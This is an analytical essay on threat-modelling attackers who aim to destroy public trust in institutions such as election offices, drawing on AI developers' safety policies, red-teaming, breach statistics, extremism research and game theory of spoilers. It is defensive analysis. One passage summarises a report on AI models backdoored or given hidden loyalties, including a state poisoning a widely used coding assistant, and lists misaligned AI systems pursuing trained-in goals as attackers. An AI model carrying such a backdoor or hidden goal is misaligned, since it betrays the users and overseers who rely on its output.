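# Threat modeling for attackers who want to destroy trust in institutions

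## What a threat model is and what changes when the goal is distrust

Threat modelling means working out, before an attack, who might attack something, what they want, what they can do and how their actions would cause harm. Engineers do it for software, governments for power grids and disease outbreaks, and AI developers now do it for their models. The resulting threat model helps an organisation decide what to test and where to spend money on defence.

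Most threat models assume a value-extracting attacker, who succeeds only by obtaining something, such as money, data or a weapon. A trust-destroying attacker succeeds when the public stops believing in an institution, such as a court, an election office, a central bank or a health agency. They may want this for its own sake or as a means to another goal. An attack that engineers would log as a failure can therefore still give a trust-destroying attacker much of what they wanted.

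### The parts of a threat model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *threat modeling* briefly defines the term as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence of something like an application or a system. For AI, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for finding a system's vulnerabilities and anticipating how someone could exploit or misuse it. In both fields, the analyst has to specify the asset, the attacker, the attacker's intent and capability, and the path from an act to a harm.

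The assets in a threat model are the things worth protecting. The glossary of ASPR, the US government's health-emergency agency, defines an asset as "anything that has value to an organization" and gives examples ranging from people and networks to locks and keyboards. Public trust fits the definition but is unlike any of the examples. Imagine an election office that posts unofficial results on a public website while staff count the paper ballots somewhere else. An analyst who works from ASPR's examples will list the server and the voter database, and will probably rank the results page low because the official count doesn't depend on it.

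A threat model needs to list capability and intent separately, because an attacker can have one without the other. Assessors following NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment consider an attacker's capability, intent and targeting when they judge how likely an attack is, according to Rolling Thunder Security's summary, *NIST SP 800-30 Rev. 1*.

AI developers have published much more about attackers' capability than about their intent. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' published safety policies, looking at cyberattacks and at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Where the policies describe an attacker at all, they mostly describe skill and resources. One refers to "low and moderate skill actors", and another to an undergraduate-level hacker with three months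 and $1 million of computing. Zhang proposes six attributes to make these descriptions more exact: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, finance and time horizon. All six concern what the attacker can do. Leaving out motive is reasonable when the question is whether a beginner could make a pathogen, because almost any reason for making one is bad enough, but it works badly when the motive determines what counts as success.

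The last part is the path to harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer whose scenarios end in a catastrophe and are built from the tasks an attacker would give the model, the capabilities they would exploit and the other tools they would use. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain is a common template in ordinary computer security. As Zhang describes it, an attacker moves through seven stages, from reconnaissance to acting on their objectives, and defenders try to stop that progress.

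Both templates put the harm at the end of a completed path. So does the NIST guide, in which assessors estimate how severe the impact will be if the attack succeeds. None of the three has an obvious place for a visible failure, meaning an attack that misses its technical goal but becomes public and may still lower trust. Suppose someone defaces the election office's results page for twenty minutes without reaching the ballots. In a threat model about altering the count, the attack failed, but voters who saw the page may still trust the election less.

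### How AI developers turn threat models into tests

Red-teaming means testing a system by having people or machines act as its attackers. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces represented Prussia and red pieces the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the practice to computer security in the 1980s. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red-teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models and neglects how models, users and their surroundings interact. This is a serious gap for attacks on trust, because the damage happens in the minds of people who hear about an event and won't appear in any transcript of a model's answers.

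A red team's instructions also affect its results, so a team told to steal data will report on theft. Bengio and colleagues report that red-teaming results vary with who is on the team and what they are told to do, and they warn that finding no risk does not show that the risk is low.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can cause, or help someone cause, a specified serious harm. Some are automatic, such as one Zhang describes with 322 questions that PhD-level virologists wrote to test practical laboratory know-how. Others measure uplift, which is how much access to the model increases the chance or scale of harm. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang recounts, novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search.

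Tests like these start from a harm that developers specify, in practice something like a working weapon or intrusion. Someone who only wanted to make the public believe that a weapon existed would need much less, and the scores would not measure that threat.

Developers use the results when deciding on safeguards, which are measures meant to stop misuse of a model. Safeguards include refusals (the model declines a request), classifiers (separate programs that screen inputs and outputs), identity checks and bans. Developers commonly strengthen them when an evaluation suggests that a model has become dangerous, so a mistaken assumption about motive in the threat model can leave a gap in the safeguards.

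### Trust and trustworthiness

Institutional trust is people's willingness to rely on an institution's competence and good faith without checking each act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* similarly describes trusting people as relying on them to be able and willing to do something, while remaining open to betrayal. Beyond some point, the more we monitor them, the less we are trusting them. Survey researchers use a looser definition. *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, defines trust as a belief that a person or institution will live up to one's expectation of positive behaviour. In the OECD's 2025 survey of 33 member countries, an average of 40% of people reported high or moderately high trust in their national government, and 43% reported low or no trust.

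Some of the people in the 43% may be right, so the figure should not be read as damage. An institution is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on, whether or not people rely on it. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher O'Neill gives the example of savers who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much. O'Neill wants people to trust the trustworthy more and everyone else less. *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*, by Alfano and Huijts, likewise argues that trust in institutions should match what is warranted, not be maximised. One of its cases is a Dutch carbon-storage project whose critics alleged that a professor's unfavourable report had never reached the decision-makers. If the allegation was true, people who trusted the project less after hearing it were reasoning well, and nobody had attacked them.

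A threat model should therefore count a loss of trust as damage only if the institution deserved that trust. This rule is hard to apply because an attacker might publish authentic proof of corruption purely to wreck an institution's standing. The attacker's motive belongs in the threat model, but the resulting distrust may still be deserved, and an analyst who counts deserved distrust as damage has begun to defend the corruption.

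Attacks can also expose real weaknesses, but people usually trust an institution to do a particular thing, and a weakness may not bear on it. The defaced results page is fair evidence that the election office is bad at running websites, but very poor evidence about how it counts paper ballots. Voters have learned something if they conclude that the office needs a better web team, but the attack has done damage if they conclude that the count was rigged.

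Somebody has to judge how much trust an institution deserves, and the institution is badly placed to do it because it has a strong incentive to label its critics "attackers". A fall in trust also doesn't show that anyone caused it on purpose. The OECD lists personal circumstances, early experiences and political leanings among the influences on trust that governments don't directly control.

### Two decision rules

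A little arithmetic shows what the change of motive does to deterrence. Suppose attackers compare what they expect to gain with what they expect to pay. A value-extracting attacker acts when

pV > c + qF

Here p is the chance of success, V is the gain, c is the cost of the attack, q is the chance that someone catches the attacker and F is the penalty.

Much existing thinking fits this rule. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, mentions the threat of prison, the qF term, as a reason most people find attacks unappealing. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI models, leaves cybercriminals off its list of top suspects because this kind of tampering takes a lot of skill and earns little compared with ransomware or data theft. Here pV is too small to outweigh c.

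A trust-destroying attacker has a second way to gain, and acts when

pS + (1 − p)dL > c + qF

S is the value the attacker places on a success, and L is the value they place on a visible failure. Thekind of failure L measures becomes public with probability d. Both rules are simplified expected-value calculations, not empirical findings, and few real attackers will work them out. They help show which term a given defence changes.

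The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let p = 0.05, V = S = 100, L = 30, d = 0.5 and c + qF = 10. The value-extracting attacker expects to gain 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is less than the expected cost of 10, and so doesn't attack. The trust-destroying attacker expects the same 5 from success and a further 0.95 × 0.5 × 30 = 14.25 from failure. The total is 19.25, nearly twice the expected cost, so this attacker goes ahead.

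The table varies the defence while keeping c + qF at 10, so any figure above 10 means an attack.

| Illustrative change | Value-extracting attacker expects | Trust-destroying attacker expects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 19.25 |
| Better defences halve p to 0.025 | 2.50 | 17.13 |
| Perfect defences bring p to 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Fewer failures become public (d = 0.25) | 5 | 12.13 |
| Far fewer failures become public (d = 0.15) | 5 | 9.28 |

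An attacker who wants to destroy trust can gain even from a failed attack. In the starting case, about three quarters of this attacker's expected value comes from failing. Even if the defence stops every attempt, an attempt is still worth 15 to the attacker against a cost of 10, so strong defences no longer deter the attacker. They are still worth buying, because a successful attack can do real harm and this attacker would still much prefer to succeed.

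Publicity can help the attacker. With these numbers, deterrence returns only when d falls below roughly 0.175, and defenders often raise d instead. An arrest leads to a trial, and an agency that has foiled a plot usually wants to announce it. Catching more attackers raises q, which is the right approach against a thief, but it may also raise d. This isn't a reason to hide attacks, because an institution that conceals them becomes less trustworthy, and if the concealment leaks, the loss of trust could be larger than the original failure would have caused. A trust-destroying attacker also gains little from a successful break-in until people hear about it, so defenders should expect some of these attackers to publicize break-ins that a thief would want to keep secret.

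Harmless-looking acts can serve the goal too. A false claim to have broken into a system, for example, has a p of zero from the start, so the rule reduces to dL > c + qF. Such a claim takes almost no resources and may carry a light penalty. If c + qF is 2 and d is 0.5 (invented figures again), any L above 4 is enough. A reviewer who looks for dangerous capability will find none, because the act doesn't need any.

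L is the most uncertain quantity. People who hear about a foiled attack might trust the institution more for having stopped it, and an attacker who understood this would set L below zero and have one more reason not to attack. An attacker who wrongly believes that a failed attack would still reduce trust will attack anyway. So we need evidence about what attackers believe to predict attacks, and separate evidence about how the public reacts to predict damage.

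The rule applies whether the attacker wants distrust for its own sake or as a means to a political end, such as overturning a result or weakening a rival government. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) describes two ways a society full of convincing fakes can go wrong. People may believe the fakes (credulity), or they may believe nothing, including true evidence (cynicism). Ferrara argues that both help strategic actors who can exploit confusion, delay or plausible deniability. When distrust is a means to a political end, the sizes of S and L depend on the later political gain. Doubt about an election count is far more useful to the attacker before officials certify the result than a year afterwards, so a fast and credible way of settling disputes makes the attack less attractive even if it blocks no attempts. If the attacker wants distrust for its own sake, settling the dispute helps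 only to the extent that it restores belief.

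## Deciding which attackers belong in the model

AI developers' descriptions of attackers mostly leave out what the attacker wants. To include attackers who want to destroy trust, the analyst therefore has to add a motive for every attacker in the model, then decide who has this particular motive, how common they are, and how to keep honest critics off the list.

### Who is in the models now

Zhang reproduces every passage that describes an attacker in the twelve safety policies, as they stood in April 2026. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Amazon describes "a non-subject matter expert" and Google DeepMind "low to medium resourced actors". Anthropic describes people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and for novel weapons it adds expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Microsoft separates experts with PhDs from medium-skilled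 people with some scientific education. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe any attacker.

None of these passages states a motive, and the closest hints are single words. OpenAI mentions "terrorists", Magic a "malicious" actor and G42 a "determined" one. A terrorist presumably has a political aim, but the word doesn't specify which aim or whether a failed attack would serve it. Meta writes that it tries to model "competent, incentivized adversaries", which acknowledges that incentives matter, but it doesn't name any in this passage.

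Zhang's own six attributes, all of them capacities, each run through four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing AI products | Makes breakthroughs in what AI can do |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery of the field |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a handful | An institution of 100 or more people |
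| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Zhang fills in the attributes for two imaginary attackers, a radicalised microbiology graduate working alone and a group of five criminals who want money. Both descriptions mention motive, and Zhang gives the criminals a time horizon of between a day and a week because they want a quick payoff, even though the profile has no place to record motive. If the same five people, with the same skills and equipment, wanted voters to doubt an election, they might wait four months for polling day, which would move their time horizon up by two tiers. It makes sense to fill in the motive first, because some of the other entries depend on it.

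A small budget is also a poor reason to exclude an attacker. Zhang bases the financial tiers partly on Oftedal's study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. An attacker who only needs the public to hear about an attempt could probably spend much less.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) goes further than the safety policies and estimates the harm itself. It models nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies. In each scenario, the expected harm per year depends on the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Intent is not a separate input, because the researchers think an analyst can infer it from the type of attacker and the method.

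That is often true. A gang that encrypts a company's files and demands payment wants money. It is much less true of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals do this to extort money, activists do it to protest, and a hostile government might do it to an election office on results night. Knowing the type of attacker isn't enough to identify the motive either. According to Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches, as reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, state-sponsored attackers had espionage as a motive in 74% of cases and money in 28%.

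Murray and colleagues acknowledge that cyberattacks can also do psychological, reputational and physical harm, but they count only economic harm, in dollars, to keep the scenarios comparable. They also assume that an attack succeeds only if every step does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 attackers each try five times a year, that 2% of attempts succeed and that each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $2 million a year, all from two successes, and the 98 failures add nothing to the estimate. But some of those failures may be visible, and an attacker who wants to destroy trust could be getting most of the benefit from the visible ones.

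Their choice of scenarios has a similar effect. They dropped unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, because hobbyists generally can't do it. This is sensible if the harm is a power cut. But a hobbyist who fails to break into a power company could still frighten its customers by posting convincing fake screenshots.

*AI Integrity*, the 2026 report on tampering with AI models, lists the motives of four kinds of attacker and the consequences each faces if caught. States want geopolitical advantage, intelligence or sabotage, and risk diplomatic damage and sanctions. Insiders are motivated by ideology, foreign recruitment or personal grievance, and risk prosecution. Terrorists want to advance a political agenda or gain a military advantage, and misaligned AI systems pursue goals that emerged in training.

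Causing distrust is not among the motives, although distrust is central to the report's opening scenario. Chinese intelligence secretly corrupts an AI coding tool that most American companies use. When researchers find out nine months later, nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code, and government and industry have to rewrite years of work. The spies want access, so they try to hide the tampering for as long as possible. An attacker who wanted to cause distrust would want someone to discover the tampering, and might announce it themselves. They could even announce tampering that never happened, if people would believe them.

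### Five profiles

*AI Integrity* has columns for motivation and consequences, which are a good start. A profile of a trust-destroying attacker also needs the attacker's attitude to publicity, since publicity is how the attack reaches its target. In the decision rule from the previous section, the attacker's attitude to being caught changes F, the penalty as the attacker feels it, and their attitude to publicity changes L, the value of a visible failure.

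The five profiles below are planning assumptions, not descriptions of real groups. Analysts can start with them but should replace them with evidence about the people who are actually threatening a particular institution.

| Profile | Aim | Resources | Attitude to being caught | Attitude to publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiler group | Break trust between two other parties | Small to moderate; may have weapons | Depends on whom they want blamed | Essential, and best while the parties are negotiating |
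| State influence operator | Weaken a rival or change its policy | Large budget, skilled staff, patience | Prefers deniability; fears retaliation | Wants the message seen and the sender hidden |
| Collapse-seeker | Bring down the social order | Usually small | May accept prison or death | Wants fame and imitators |
| Protest hoaxer | Discredit a company or policy | Very small | Often plans to own up | The whole point |
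| Aggrieved insider | Punish or expose an employer | Little money, excellent access | Fears prosecution and losing a career | Wants the employer shamed, usually anonymously |

Unlike the other four attackers, a spoiler targets the trust between two particular parties, such as a government and a rebel army close to a peace agreement. The general public's trust may not matter much, so a defender should monitor whether each negotiating team still believes the other can control its own side, rather than opinion polls.

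State operators have the most to lose if someone identifies them. *AI Integrity* assesses that states are the most likely to tamper with AI models, but that the risk of attribution restrains them. Political deception also comes from domestic groups. Appel, Kim and colleagues, in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, studied 13 politically motivated networks that Meta removed from Facebook and Instagram. Five came from Russia, two from Iran and two from the United States. The network that reached the most Facebook users belonged to Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the nonprofit Turning Point USA.

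Protest hoaxers are almost the opposite. Someone who issues a false press release to embarrass a company, as an activist did to the Australian coal miner Whitehaven in 2013, may intend to reveal the trick within hours. A hoaxer who plans to confess has already accepted the penalty, so improving the chance of catching them achieves little. Giving journalists a faster way to check press releases would do more.

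Insiders need the least help from technology. They know the systems and where monitoring is weak, and they may have access to real documents, which gives the public good reason to believe them. The insider profile is also the hardest to use fairly, because most whistleblowers also have a grievance and access to documents.

### People who want society to collapse

The collapse-seeker looks like the purest case of a trust-destroying attacker. In 2025 the FBI began using the term "nihilistic violent extremists" for a similar category. It covers people who commit crimes, in the United States or abroad, to further political, social or religious goals that come mainly from "a hatred of society at large" and a desire to make society collapse through "indiscriminate chaos, destruction, and social instability".

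The case for the term is mostly practical. Just Security's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism* argues that a shared term helps investigators coordinate, because different offices had been using different words for the same kind of case. It also cites a preliminary review that found more than two dozen federal arrests in recent years that would fit the definition. Although it defends the term, it raises the concern that officials could use it to draw attention away from white supremacist violence.

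In *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing* (2026), the threat analyst Bennett Clifford argues that the term is a contradiction and should be abandoned. Nihilists believe that nothing has value or purpose, but the FBI's definition requires them to have political, social or religious goals. Clifford also objects that the FBI has grouped very different people together because they use the same online spaces. One of the groups, 764, extorts children into producing sexual images and harming themselves. Another, No Lives Matter, follows accelerationism, a neo-Nazi ideology whose supporters try to speed up the collapse of society so that they can build a white supremacist order afterwards. In 2024, No Lives Matter publicly repudiated 764 for not following that ideology closely enough.

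Analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, agree that the definition is bad but think that nihilistic violence is real. In Just Security's *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*, they argue that the definition could apply to most extremists, since jihadists and white supremacists also hate society at large and many of them want it to collapse. They also argue that it misses attackers who have no political goal. A 16-year-old in Finland who stabbed several girls at school apparently wrote that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting". The analysts linked at least eight incidents of mass violence in the United States in a single year to nihilistic subcultures, and counted twice as many deaths from those incidents as from ideological attacks.

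Their examples of misclassification are fairly damning. Authorities applied the FBI's term to a Wisconsin teenager accused of murdering his parents and plotting to assassinate President Trump, although he wrote in his manifesto that he hoped to save the white race. The FBI called the bombing of a California fertility clinic nihilistic, but the bomber seems to have followed an obscure moral doctrine opposed to all human reproduction, and had called nihilists "sociopathic" online. Clifford adds the May 2026 shooting at the Islamic Center of San Diego, which some media reports tied to the category. The attackers' purported 75-page manifesto mentions nihilism only once, as something to fight against.

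The dispute matters for threat modelling because these people want different things. Accelerationists belong in a model of attacks on trust because they would see a loss of belief in courts or elections as a step towards the society they want. Members of 764 mostly want status within their own network, sexual gratification and violence, and they don't obviously care whether anyone trusts the central bank. They are dangerous, but they should be modelled as a threat to children. The same goes for a school attacker who wants to be famous. If an analyst copies the FBI's category into the threat model, most of the cases in it may have nothing to do with institutional trust.

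The critics' evidence is still useful for the column on publicity. Clifford has seen people tied to 764 and similar groups brag that the authorities now rank them as a "terrorist threat" alongside al-Qaeda, and argues that the FBI's attention has given potential members another reason to join. Such people find part of the penalty rewarding, and an official announcement about how dangerous they are might give them better publicity than they could get any other way.

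Violent groups are small, but other people may share the wish to bring everything down. The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux have tried to measure that wish with a survey scale called the "need for chaos". Respondents say how far they agree with eight statements, including that society should be burned to the ground. In a 2018 draft, about a quarter of respondents agreed with that statement, and about 40% agreed that our institutions are beyond fixing and that we need to tear them down and start again. The published version, *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (2023), covers eight studies in the United States. People who scored highly were more willing to share hostile rumours about politicians, even after the researchers accounted for party loyalty. The researchers suggest that some people who want status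 and feel shut out of society hope to gain from upheaval.

The scale may measure more than one thing. In *Some people just want to watch the world burn* (2021), Arceneaux, Petersen and others analysed surveys from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found signs of different types among high scorers. Some seemed to enjoy destruction for its own sake, while others wanted to destroy in order to rebuild. Someone who wants to replace a country's institutions may just be a frustrated reformer. Agreeing with a dramatic sentence in a survey also has no consequences, and some people will do it as a joke or to show that they are angry.

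I would be wrong to read 40%, or even a quarter, as a share of potential attackers.

### How common the motive is

Records of actual attacks are a better guide to how common each kind of attacker is, though they have problems too. The largest regular collection is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. According to *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary by the security company Positive Technologies, money was a motive in 88% of the breaches and espionage in 13%. A breach can have more than one motive, so the shares can total more than 100%.

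The figures vary a lot by sector.

| Victims | Financial | Espionage | Ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium-sized businesses | 100% | none listed | none listed |
| Finance and insurance | 98% | 3% | none listed |
| Education | 78% | 21% | 2% |
| Public administration | 69% | 33% | 2% |
| Utilities | 36% | 71% | none listed |

Of these categories, ideology is the closest to wanting to destroy trust, and it is rare even among attacks on governments. It was the motive in two per cent of the 2,410 breaches in public administration, or about 48 if analysts could assign a motive to every breach. Only some of those attackers will have wanted people to stop trusting an institution, and others may have wanted to publicise a cause.

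Breach data probably undercounts trust-destroying attackers. Verizon counts an event as a breach only if someone confirms that data reached an unauthorised person, which excludes most denial-of-service attacks and would exclude a false claim of a break-in. Some of the espionage cases could also be the first stage of an attack on trust, if the spies later publish what they took. The full version of Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) explains that its analysts have expanded their bulk collection of data on extortion and espionage campaigns, which probably raises the shares of those two motives. The 2% figure therefore suggests that wanting distrust is an unusual motive among people who steal data, but it isn't an estimate of how many attackers have that motive.

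Online deception is a more natural place to look for people attacking trust, but profit is a common motive there too. Alongside the 13 political networks, Appel and colleagues studied 36 that used American politics as bait to make money. On Facebook, the profit-seeking networks reached 27.7 million US adults and the political ones 15.3 million. On Instagram, the profit-seeking networks reached about 35,000 people and the political ones 2.9 million. Three of the 49 networks reached more than 70% of everyone who saw any of this material, and two of those three were profit-seeking.

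These numbers also have a selection problem, because they include only networks that Meta caught, and the profit-seeking ones are included only because Meta noticed them posting about US politics. The 13 political networks aren't all trying to destroy trust. A network that wants one candidate to win may be content for people to trust the election, as long as that candidate wins.

The study also shows why an analyst should separate motive from harm. Appel and colleagues examined whether people who saw posts from two of the networks, run for money from Kosovo and North Macedonia, believed less in the legitimacy of the 2020 election. Most of the association between seeing the posts and doubting the election disappeared once the researchers adjusted for what people were like beforehand, and they warn against concluding either that the posts had an effect or that they had none. But someone who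 only wants advertising revenue could still damage trust in an election as a by-product, and a threat model limited to people who hate institutions would leave them out.

### How much effort this attacker deserves

How much to spend on defending against an attack depends on how much harm it does as well as how often it happens. The rarer a type of attack is, the more harm each one must do to account for a given share of the total. In an invented example, an election office expects 100 attacks a year, 98 by people who want money and two by people who want to destroy trust. If an average attack for money does one unit of harm, each attack on trust would have to do about 5.4 units for the two to make up a tenth of the total harm, and 49 units to make up half.

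The figure of 49 sounds absurd for a furniture shop, but not for an election office in the week of a close result. Verizon recorded 7,152 breaches at small and medium-sized businesses and listed money as the only motive, so a typical small business can reasonably leave this attacker out. Institutions should include the attacker if they can't do their job unless people believe them, particularly if there are short periods when a loss of belief would be hard to reverse. Examples include election offices, banks, and health agencies during an epidemic.

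Even these institutions don't need a separate programme to begin with, because most of the defences are the same. Patching a server, for example, keeps out both thieves and saboteurs. The easiest first step is to ask, for each scenario already in the threat model, what would happen if the attack failed in public and what would happen if someone falsely claimed that it had succeeded. If the answers are alarming, it is worth writing a full profile and testing against it. Otherwise, the analyst can stop there.

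My guess is that this would take a small team days rather than months, and that a few scenarios would provide most of the value.

### Keeping critics out of the model

Institutions already have an incentive to label their critics attackers, and a threat model of people who want to reduce trust gives them an opportunity to do so. If reducing trust is enough to make someone an attacker, the model would include a journalist who exposes corruption at a health agency, quite possibly intending to reduce trust in it, and an employee who leaks evidence of a cover-up.

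A better test is what the person did. An act belongs in the model if it relies on deceiving the public or on coercion, which here includes violence, threats, sabotage and breaking into systems. Otherwise it stays out, however much trust falls and however much the person dislikes the institution. Motive helps predict what an attacker will do, but it can't define who is an attacker, because many honest critics would also be delighted to see an institution lose its reputation.

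Deception has to mean more than being wrong. A campaigner who misreads a budget and accuses a ministry of hiding money has made a mistake, and the ministry should correct it. The campaigner would be deceiving people only if they knew the claim was false, or made it up without caring whether it was true. Satire that its audience can recognise as satire isn't deception either.

Appel and colleagues define a network as deceptive if it misleads people about who is behind it, and point out that such a network may post only true statements. For example, one person might use 400 accounts to share an accurate report about a failing hospital, making it look as if 400 worried citizens had posted it. The accounts belong in the threat model, but the report doesn't, and the hospital still has to answer it.

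This definition is too wide to adopt unchanged because it also covers people who conceal that they are coordinating, which dissidents and whistleblowers often have to do for their own safety. For threat modelling, it seems better to ask whether the concealment gives the public a false idea of the evidence. An anonymous employee who says "I work here and I saw this" is hiding a name but may be telling the truth about everything that matters, whereas a foreign agent who says the same thing is lying about the fact that makes the claim credible.

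Leaks are the hardest case because one leak can involve several acts by different people. Suppose a hacker breaks into a ministry and publishes authentic emails that prove bribery. The break-in was coercive, so it belongs in the model, and the ministry should try to prevent another. The emails are still evidence of bribery, and a reporter who checks and publishes them has deceived and coerced nobody. If the hacker mixed forged emails in with the real ones, the forgeries belong in the model too. An employee who had lawful access to the emails and passed them to a reporter does not belong in the model, even if the employee broke a confidentiality rule. Rule-breaking isn't the test, and some institutions write their rules to prevent exactly this kind of disclosure.

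The test puts some sympathetic people inside the model. A protest hoaxer deceives the public, even if only for an hour and for a cause that many people support. Including the hoaxer means that the institution should expect such hoaxes and prepare for them, not that the hoaxer deserves the same response as a bomber.

An undercover reporter is a more awkward case because they deceive the staff to get in. The reporter stays out of the model as long as they publish an honest account of what happened and how they found out, since the public then gets a more accurate picture.

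Institutions will still be tempted to list critics as attackers, so it helps to require written reasons. Before adding anyone to the model, the analyst should record the specific false claim, false identity or coercive act, and the evidence for it. Someone outside the institution should be able to check the entry. Writing only "undermines confidence in our work" would not be enough.

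## Tracing how an attack turns into distrust

After listing the attackers, an analyst still has to explain why an attack would lower trust in the institution. People sometimes think better of their government after a bombing, and customers rarely leave a bank because someone robbed it. The most careful account of when an attack does lower trust comes from research on peace talks, where extremists have often tried to make two sides stop believing each other.

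### How spoilers wreck a peace deal

*Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), by the political scientists Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter, uses game theory to explain why extremists manage to wreck some peace processes and not others. In a game-theoretic model, which is mathematical, each player chooses their best move given what they expect the others to do. The players here are a government, the moderate leaders it is negotiating with, and the spoilers, who are extremists on the moderates' own side who would rather have no deal.

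Each player is uncertain about something. The government doesn't know whether the moderates mean to keep the agreement or are strong enough to control their extremists. The moderates know their own intentions but can't prove them, because a leader who planned to cheat would make the same promises. They also can't be sure the government will keep its side. The extremists don't know whether an attack will get past the moderates' police.

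In outline, events then run like this:

1. The government and the moderates agree a deal that leaves each of them exposed if the other cheats.
2. The moderates decide how hard to crack down on the extremists.
3. The extremists attack if they think it could wreck the deal.
4. The government sees whether an attack got through, but not much of the effort that went into preventing it.
5. The government revises its belief in the moderates' good faith, and walks away if that belief has fallen too far.

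After a successful attack, the government has to judge whether the moderates couldn't stop it or chose not to. If they already looked weak, the government can attribute the attack to inability and learns little about their intentions. If they looked strong enough to stop it, the government starts to suspect that they let it happen. Spoilers therefore damage trust most when the moderates seem strong.

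Kydd and Walter's main example is Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader during the peace process of the 1990s. Israelis kept asking whether he was unable or unwilling to stop attacks by the militant group Hamas. Kydd and Walter later argued in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006) that attacks became especially effective after Arafat won the 1996 Palestinian election, because he then looked powerful enough to crack down. Hamas also stepped up its attacks before the Israeli elections of 1996 and 2001. This fits the model well, but it is a weak test because it is a single conflict that they chose to illustrate the model.

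A reputation for competence can make an attack on an institution more damaging. If a statistics office that constantly makes mistakes publishes a wrong unemployment figure, people will assume it made another one, but if the office has a spotless record, some will suspect the error was deliberate.

### Spoiling among the other strategies

Kydd and Walter see terrorism as a way for weak groups to change what people believe. Anyone can make a threat, so these groups use violence to make their message credible. Their 2006 article sets out five strategies, each with its own audience.

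| Strategy | Audience | What the terrorists want it to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Attrition | Enemy government | We can keep hurting you until you give in |
| Intimidation | People the group wants to control | We can punish you, and the government can't stop us |
| Provocation | The group's own population | The government is evil |
| Spoiling | Enemy government and its public | The moderates won't keep their word |
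| Outbidding | The group's own population | We are more committed than our rivals |

Spoiling and provocation directly target perceptions of trustworthiness. Provocation works only if the government overreacts in a way that makes it look evil. Intimidation also damages trust, though it mostly undermines belief in the government's competence. A group can pursue several of these strategies at once, sometimes with a single bombing.

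A spoiling attack doesn't have to kill anyone. In 1979, Iranian radicals took 52 Americans hostage in Tehran three days after Iran's fairly moderate prime minister shook hands with the US national security adviser in front of cameras. Kydd and Walter argue that the radicals acted because relations between the two countries might improve.

An analyst can apply the model to a public institution by putting the institution in the moderates' place and the public in the government's. The fit isn't perfect. The moderates come under suspicion partly because the attackers belong to their own side, whereas hardly anyone thinks a hospital hit by ransomware wanted the attack. When outsiders attack an institution, the public will suspect bad faith only if people can imagine why the institution would have allowed it, for example because the governing party gains from the disruption or the attacker used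 to work there.

### The change in belief, with numbers

Suppose people start 80% confident that an institution is acting in good faith. When the institution seems strong, they expect an attack to succeed with probability 0.1 if the institution is acting in good faith and 0.5 if it isn't. When it seems weak, they expect those probabilities to be 0.4 and 0.5. These numbers are invented for illustration.

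It helps to imagine 100 strong-looking institutions, 80 honest and 20 not, each facing one attempt. Attacks get through at 8 of the honest ones and 10 of the dishonest ones. Someone who knows only that an attack got through should therefore put the chance of good faith at 8 in 18:

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

Among 100 weak-looking institutions, attacks get through at 32 honest ones and 10 dishonest ones. After a successful attack, the chance that such an institution was acting in good faith is therefore 32 in 42, or about 0.76. The same event lowers belief in the strong institution's good faith by 36 percentage points, but lowers belief in the weak one's by only four.

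The size of the drop also depends on where people start.

| Belief in good faith before (illustrative) | After, if the institution seemed strong | After, if it seemed weak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

If people stop relying on an institution once their belief falls below 0.5, the attack on a strong institution doesn't change what the most trusting people do. The 0.2 group had already stopped relying on it. The people who change their behaviour start with fairly high but not total trust, and an average across the population could hide them.

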